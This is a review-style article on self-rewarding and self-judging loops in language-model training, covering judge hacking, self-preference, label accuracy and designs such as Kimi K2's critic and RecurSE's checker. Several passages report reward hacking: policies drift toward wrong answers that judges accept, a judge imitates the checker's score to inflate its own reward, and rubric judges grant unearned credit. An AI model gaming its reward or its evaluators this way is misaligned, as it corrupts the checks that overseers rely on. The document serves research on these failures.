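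Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or fewer had no measurable self-preference, but the 32-billion-parameter version still favored its own answers by 11.9 points. Asking judges to reason before voting did not reliably reduce self-preference. For open-ended tasks, other AI models decided which answer was better, so those results are less certain than those for math and code.

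The simpler explanation is in some ways worse for a self-rewarding loop. Self-preference largely cancels out when the same model wrote both answers in a pair, but a judge that can't recognize bad answers to questions it finds difficult will mislabel pairs where the policy most needs correction. This explanation also fits Zhou's finding that the wrong answers fooled judges from other model families.

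### Is the judge's ability or its lead over the policy more important?

Zachary Kenton and colleagues support the view that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Another possibility is that some judges are easier to fool than others, regardless of the policy. In same-size training, making both models larger would help if hacking depends on the judge's own ability, but not if it depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy.

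Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested for this drift with twelve combinations of policy and judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first trained them on 2,000 worked solutions to GSM8K problems, then against frozen judges that answered only "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution was correct. Each judge's threshold was set so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

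These are the results for the Qwen2.5 judges. A judge's ability is the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so a judge that guesses would score 0.5. The final acceptance rate is the average over steps 101–150.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's ability | Wrong answers accepted, start → end | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
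| 0.5B | 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B (same size) | 0.677 | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

The same-size result is the most relevant. The policy started with a respectable 61% accuracy and wrote out its working, but it got much worse while the judge came to accept almost all of its answers. So severe drift doesn't require Zhou's restricted format. But Wang's setup was unusually easy to exploit in other ways, because the judges did not reason before answering and no penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

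The accepted mistakes could be simple. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

None of the twelve combinations raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points at any stage. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward instead, the 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 points. With the same reward, the 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance, so the judges can't be the only reason for its lack of progress.

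Some combinations looked successful during training, including the 1.5B policy with the 3B judge. That policy was mostly giving its usual answers more consistently, as the theory of sharpening predicts. Its accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but when it always chose its most probable next token, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance.

The judge's ability predicted how badly the policy fooled it better than the judge's lead over the policy did. More capable judges ended up accepting fewer of the wrong answers they would originally have rejected, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30, and its confidence interval included zero.

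The drift was faster where the judge had the larger lead over the policy, which also counts against the idea that the lead is decisive. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, but it took only about 26 steps to start accepting half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at first, compared with about 90 steps for the 7B judge.

Wang tested only twelve combinations, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the policy, and the exception, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved about as many problems as the policy it judged. The experiment therefore hardly tests the case that concerned Kenton and colleagues, where the judge is clearly weaker. GPT-4o successfully judged a model that was better than it at integration, which suggests that a weaker solver can still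 be a useful judge, but only on a task where checking is relatively easy.

Parameter count is a poor guide to a judge's ability. Policies got a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge to accept 85% of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start, compared with 37% for a Qwen2.5 judge of the same size. Even a strict judge may become lenient during training. Among the Qwen3 models that Zhou tested on 128 problems, the 8-billion-parameter one accepted the fewest wrong answers before training, 44%, but it accepted 93% afterward.

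## What changes when self-judging is tied to an outside check?

A self-judging loop seems to improve only if its labels are fairly accurate, so a modest amount of outside correction can determine whether it improves or collapses. Developers can use known answers, program tests or human data to train the judge before the loop starts, to correct it during training, or only to choose when to stop. Few have tested whether their check was necessary.

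### How accurate do the labels have to be?

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of a self-rewarding loop's labels. Llama 3.1 8B answered safety-related prompts and judged its own answers, and GPT-5 judged the same answers as a reference. The two models agreed on 84.8% of answers before training. The researchers then either corrected some of the labels on which the models disagreed, or flipped a share $\epsilon$ of those on which they agreed. Flipping lowers the initial agreement to $0.848\,(1-\epsilon)$.

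| Change to the labels | Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Answer quality after three rounds (89.9% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Some wrong labels corrected | Above 84.8% | 95.6% |
| None | 84.8% | 92.2% |
| 5% of matching labels flipped | 80.6% | 90.2% |
| 15% flipped | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 60% flipped | 33.9% | 55.6% |
| 80% flipped | 17.0% | 11.6% |

Flipping 5% of the matching labels removed nearly all of the loop's 2.3-point gain, and flipping 15% turned it into a 13-point loss. With corrected labels, the gain was 5.7 points. But GPT-5 both corrected the labels and graded the final answers, so the policy may have partly learned GPT-5's particular standard. The point at which the loop starts to do harm also depends on the model and the task, and it differed for Llama 3.2 3B.

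Most of the damage from moderately bad labels came from updating the judge. With 15% of matching labels flipped, the first update lowered quality by only about half a point. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed along with the policy, but by 0.1 points when the researchers froze the judge. Updating the judge can therefore amplify bad labels, but this result doesn't show that freezing it is better when the labels are mostly right.

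A frozen judge also keeps its biases. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) rewards a policy for agreeing with itself on problems with images, and uses a frozen copy of the starting policy as a judge to adjust that reward. When the judge's raw score was the whole reward, the policy settled too early on answers the judge scored highly.

### Outside labels before the loop

The original self-rewarding loop did little for mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it by having the model compare single steps of a solution instead of scoring the whole solution. In an earlier test of both kinds of judging, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.88 for comparing steps and 0.32 for scoring solutions, but the two differed both in whether it judged a step or a whole solution and in whether it compared or scored.

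Much of the model's skill at judging steps came from human labels and other models. The researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to mark each solution step as good or bad, using PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels. They used this model to pick the best and worst of several possible next steps, then had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, compare the two in both orders and explain its choice. They kept a pair only if o1 gave the same verdict both times and agreed with the step-marking model. This left about 4,200 judging examples for training and 500 for testing. The seed data also included 28,889 worked solutions, which o1 had divided into steps.

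After fine-tuning on both sets, the model can start the loop. For each new step, it writes six candidates and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The model adds the chosen step to its solution and continues. If all six candidates have the same number of wins, it discards the previous step and tries again from that point.

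DPO works as usual, except that the implicit reward belongs to one step $s_l$, given the problem $x$ and the steps before it:

$$h_\theta(s_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})}$$

If a solution goes wrong at its fourth step, training can make that step less probable without penalizing the three correct steps before it. Ordinary DPO on whole solutions can't do this.

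The three rounds used 400, 800 and 1,200 math problems. Zhang and colleagues ran them on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math and compared the results with ordinary self-rewarding on whole solutions. These are average accuracies on six math tests, in percent:

| Model | What it judges | Before fine-tuning | After seed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Whole solutions | 36.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
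| 7B | Single steps | 36.1 | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B | Whole solutions | 48.6 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B | Single steps | 48.6 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

The loop with single steps added 4.4 points to the 7B model and 4.7 to the 72B model. For the 7B model, that is much less than the 15 points it gained from the seed data.

Even these gains depend heavily on two small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, but each counts as much in the average as tests with hundreds or thousands. The 72B model solved only three more problems on AIME and five more on AMC. On the other four tests, the loop added 1.3 points to the 72B model and 2.6 to the 7B model, while judging whole solutions added 0.2 and 0.9. Judging steps still looks better, but by a small margin.

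The judge did not improve during the loop. Training on the seed data raised the 7B model's accuracy on the 500 test pairs from 57.2% to 92.8%, and during the loop its accuracy stayed between 91.6% and 92.2%. The 72B model rose from 73.4% to 95.6% with the seed data and ended the loop at 95.6%. None of the changes during the loop was larger than six pairs, though Zhang and colleagues interpret them as a dip followed by a recovery. The test may be easy, because it contains only pairs on which o1 and the step-marking model agreed.

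The experiment did not vary the judging examples or include a run without them, so it can't show how much of the judge's training had to come from human labels or o1. The 7B judge probably needed some training of this kind, since it was only slightly better than chance without any.

### What developers disclose

Developers have described self-judging in large models but published little that isolates its effect. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported using DeepSeek-V3's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. It said the method improved results in subjective evaluations, but did not publish a comparison with a model trained without it.

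Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, described a more elaborate system for Kimi K2 in July 2025. For math, programming and other tasks with a definite result, the reward came from known answers or program tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 ranked its own answers by comparing them in pairs. Moonshot calls the part of the model that ranks answers the critic, and trained it on a mix of public and in-house preference data during supervised fine-tuning.

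The critic used three kinds of rubrics. Core rubrics covered general qualities such as clarity, natural conversation and objectivity. To prevent reward hacking, prescriptive rubrics prohibited particular tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff wrote the third kind for specific instructions. The critic could weigh most of the rubrics against its own preferences, but Moonshot could make some mandatory.

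The outside check continued throughout training. The Kimi team kept updating the critic with K2's new answers to verifiable tasks, as it also describes in its announcement. Moonshot does not give the exact update rule. For example, if K2 writes two solutions to a problem and the answer key shows that only one is right, the critic can learn to prefer that one. Moonshot expects this to improve the critic's judgment of answers to tasks without an answer key.

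That expectation is plausible, since the critic would at least be learning from K2's current answers rather than old ones. But Moonshot published no version of K2 without the updates, and no measurement of the critic's accuracy before and after them. K2 did well in open-ended tests, with a win rate of 85.0% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard's second version, and it was the highest-ranked open model in a public arena based on more than 3,000 user votes. Those results reflect all of K2's training, so they can't show how much the critic contributed or whether the verifiable tasks improved its judgment of prose.

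Less is clear about the successors. According to Kili Technology, a data-labeling company, DeepSeek-V4 (2026) handles tasks that are hard to verify with a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment instead of producing only a number. Kili says this reduces the need for human annotation but still requires evaluation data guided by rubrics. This account is secondhand, and Kili sells such data. A generative reward model also need not be the policy judging itself.

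### Human labels that only decide when to stop

In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use much less outside labeling and train a judge rather than a policy that writes answers. For each answer, written by one of 16 models, the judge reads a list of criteria, writes out its reasoning and marks each one YES or NO. A *checker* then reads the judge's reasoning and verdicts and gives them a score from 0 to 4, which is the only reward. The checker is a copy of the judge, and the researchers update it to match the judge after every training step.

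The two share the same parameters, so only their instructions and output formats keep them apart. At first, the researchers considered having the checker also answer YES or NO. Training the judge to say YES more often then made the checker more likely to say YES too, which raised the reward whether or not the judge was right. In a comparison between training steps 10 and 100, the two formats gave these results:

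| Checker's output | Judge's YES rate | Reward | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | 73.0% → 79.1% | 0.465 → 0.698 | 72.9% → 73.0% |
| Score from 0 to 4 | 70.7% → 69.5% | 0.484 → 0.656 | 72.4% → 78.7% |

The numerical score blocks this shortcut, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others may remain. They also had to reject outputs in which the judge imitated the checker's score to influence its own reward. The checker, unlike a judge that has to answer first, reads the judge's reasoning before making its own judgment, so it could still accept persuasive mistakes.

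Human labels enter through a set of 100 prompts with about 250 difficult criteria. A language model proposed the correct verdicts and people verified them. Every ten steps, the researchers use this set to calculate

$$V=\frac{A+2(1-e)}{3}$$

where $A$ is the judge's accuracy and $e$ is the checker's average error as a share of the 4-point scale. If the judge gets three of four criteria right, the correct score is 3, so a checker that gives it a 4 has an error of 0.25. The checker's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores, and both can be wrong.

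For Qwen3.5-9B, $V$ peaked at about 0.74 after 130 steps. By step 200, the judge's accuracy on the 100 prompts had risen further, from 73.7% to 75.9%, but the checker's average error had grown from 1.03 to 1.32 points, which lowers $V$ to about 0.70. Tests that played no part in the choice suggest that stopping at step 130 was right:

| Test | Untrained judge | Own checker, step 130 | Own checker, step 200 | Frozen checker, peak | Larger 27B checker, peak |
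|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 monitoring prompts | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% | 62.7% | 73.1% |
| HealthBench (agreement with physicians) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% | 85.0% | 79.8% |
| RubricBench (choosing the better answer) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 79.9% |
| CheckEval (correlation with human ratings of summaries) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 | 0.442 | 0.471 |

If the researchers had stopped when the judge's accuracy on the 100 prompts peaked, they would have chosen step 180. The step-180 judge beat the untrained one on only two of four outside tests, while the step-130 judge beat it on all four. This is good evidence that measuring the checker's error was useful for this model. It mattered less for the other two models. With Gemma-4-E4B, accuracy alone would have selected the same step, and Qwen3.6-27B was about as good at the end of training as at the chosen step on most tests.

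Liu and colleagues conclude that the checker has to improve along with the judge, but their results are more mixed. At its peak, the version with a frozen checker did nearly as well on HealthBench as the version with an improving checker, and equally well on summaries, although its HealthBench accuracy later fell to 76.0%. The version with a larger, fixed checker did better than the one with an improving checker on two of the four tests. A larger judge also made little difference in *Grad2Reward* (2026), where a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that judged itself did nearly as well on open-ended medical and science questions as policies trained with judges of up to 30 billion parameters.

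The RecurSE judge's labels also helped train a policy. DPO with these labels raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 83.9% to 85.5% on GuideBench, a test of following guidelines, and from 34.3% to 36.7% on SOP-Maze, a test of business procedures. Labels from the untrained judge brought almost no gain on either. On GPQA's science questions, the trained judge's labels raised the score by only 0.6 points, but the untrained judge's labels lowered it by 1.9.

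Updating the judge thus amplified errors in Zhu and colleagues' loop but often helped in Liu and colleagues' loop. These results are compatible because an updated judge can pass on improvements as well as mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also trained their model to write answers, which changed its judging as a side effect, while Liu and colleagues trained the judging itself and stopped when the checker became less accurate.

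### How much outside information do the designs use?

| Design | Outside information | When it enters | Did an experiment remove or vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5's verdicts | When the researchers correct labels | Yes. Corrected labels more than doubled the gain |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human step labels, o1's verdicts and worked solutions | Before the loop | No |
| Kimi K2 | Preference data, human-written rubrics, known answers and program tests | Before and throughout training | None published |
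| Liu and colleagues | Ready-made criteria and about 250 human-verified verdicts | Criteria with every prompt, verdicts every ten steps | Yes, for the stopping rule. It clearly helped one of three models |

Liu and colleagues' design uses the fewest outside verdicts by far. Over 200 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight judgments per prompt, the Qwen3.5-9B judge made 51,200 judgments, and no human verdict affected the reward for any of them. But the judge still gets a lot of outside information from the criteria, which specify what a good answer to each prompt should contain. A model that had to invent its own criteria would have a harder task.

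Outside information supplied before the loop starts can make a poor judge usable, as the judging examples did in the original loop, but it can't correct a judge that gets worse later. Human labels used only to decide when to stop can limit that damage, but they can't show the model which of its judgments were wrong. Continual updates from known answers could in principle do both, so it is unfortunate that no ablation has been published for K2.

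### What stays unanchored in writing and advice

A program can check only part of an open-ended answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check against a known target from "fuzzy" ones that require a model to interpret the answer. If someone asks for a 200-word letter requesting a raise, a program can count the words and look for the salary figure. The judge model must still decide whether the letter is tactful or likely to persuade the employer.

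Detailed criteria don't remove the need for judgment either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists ways judges give unearned credit. One criterion required at least three examples, each with an explanation, but the judge gave full credit for several examples without checking that each was explained. A policy trained on such verdicts gets no extra reward for writing the explanations.

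Some methods lack an outside check and use another internal one instead. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one model writes research reports and also selects the criteria for grading them. As evaluator, it gets a higher reward when its criteria lead to reports with matching conclusions, even if those conclusions are false. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic to give useful feedback on drafts. One version of the critic's reward depends on whether a judge prefers the revised draft to the original, so if the judge prefers ornate prose, the critic will learn to ask for it.

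The best evidence that judging skill can carry over to open-ended answers comes from Liu and colleagues' tests against physicians' verdicts and human ratings of summaries. For summaries, the correlation rose only slightly, from 0.422 to 0.441. Human ratings are also a limited check on advice, because a rater usually sees the answer but not what happens to a person who follows it.

A judge's standards can make advice worse in a way that known answers won't correct. Moonshot warns that K2's rubrics may favor confident answers even to ambiguous questions, because they penalize hedging and disclaimers and reward a single clear recommendation. An answer key would expose a confident mistake in mathematics, but there is no key for whether someone should leave a secure job, so an answer that leaves out a serious doubt could earn a higher reward than one that mentions it.
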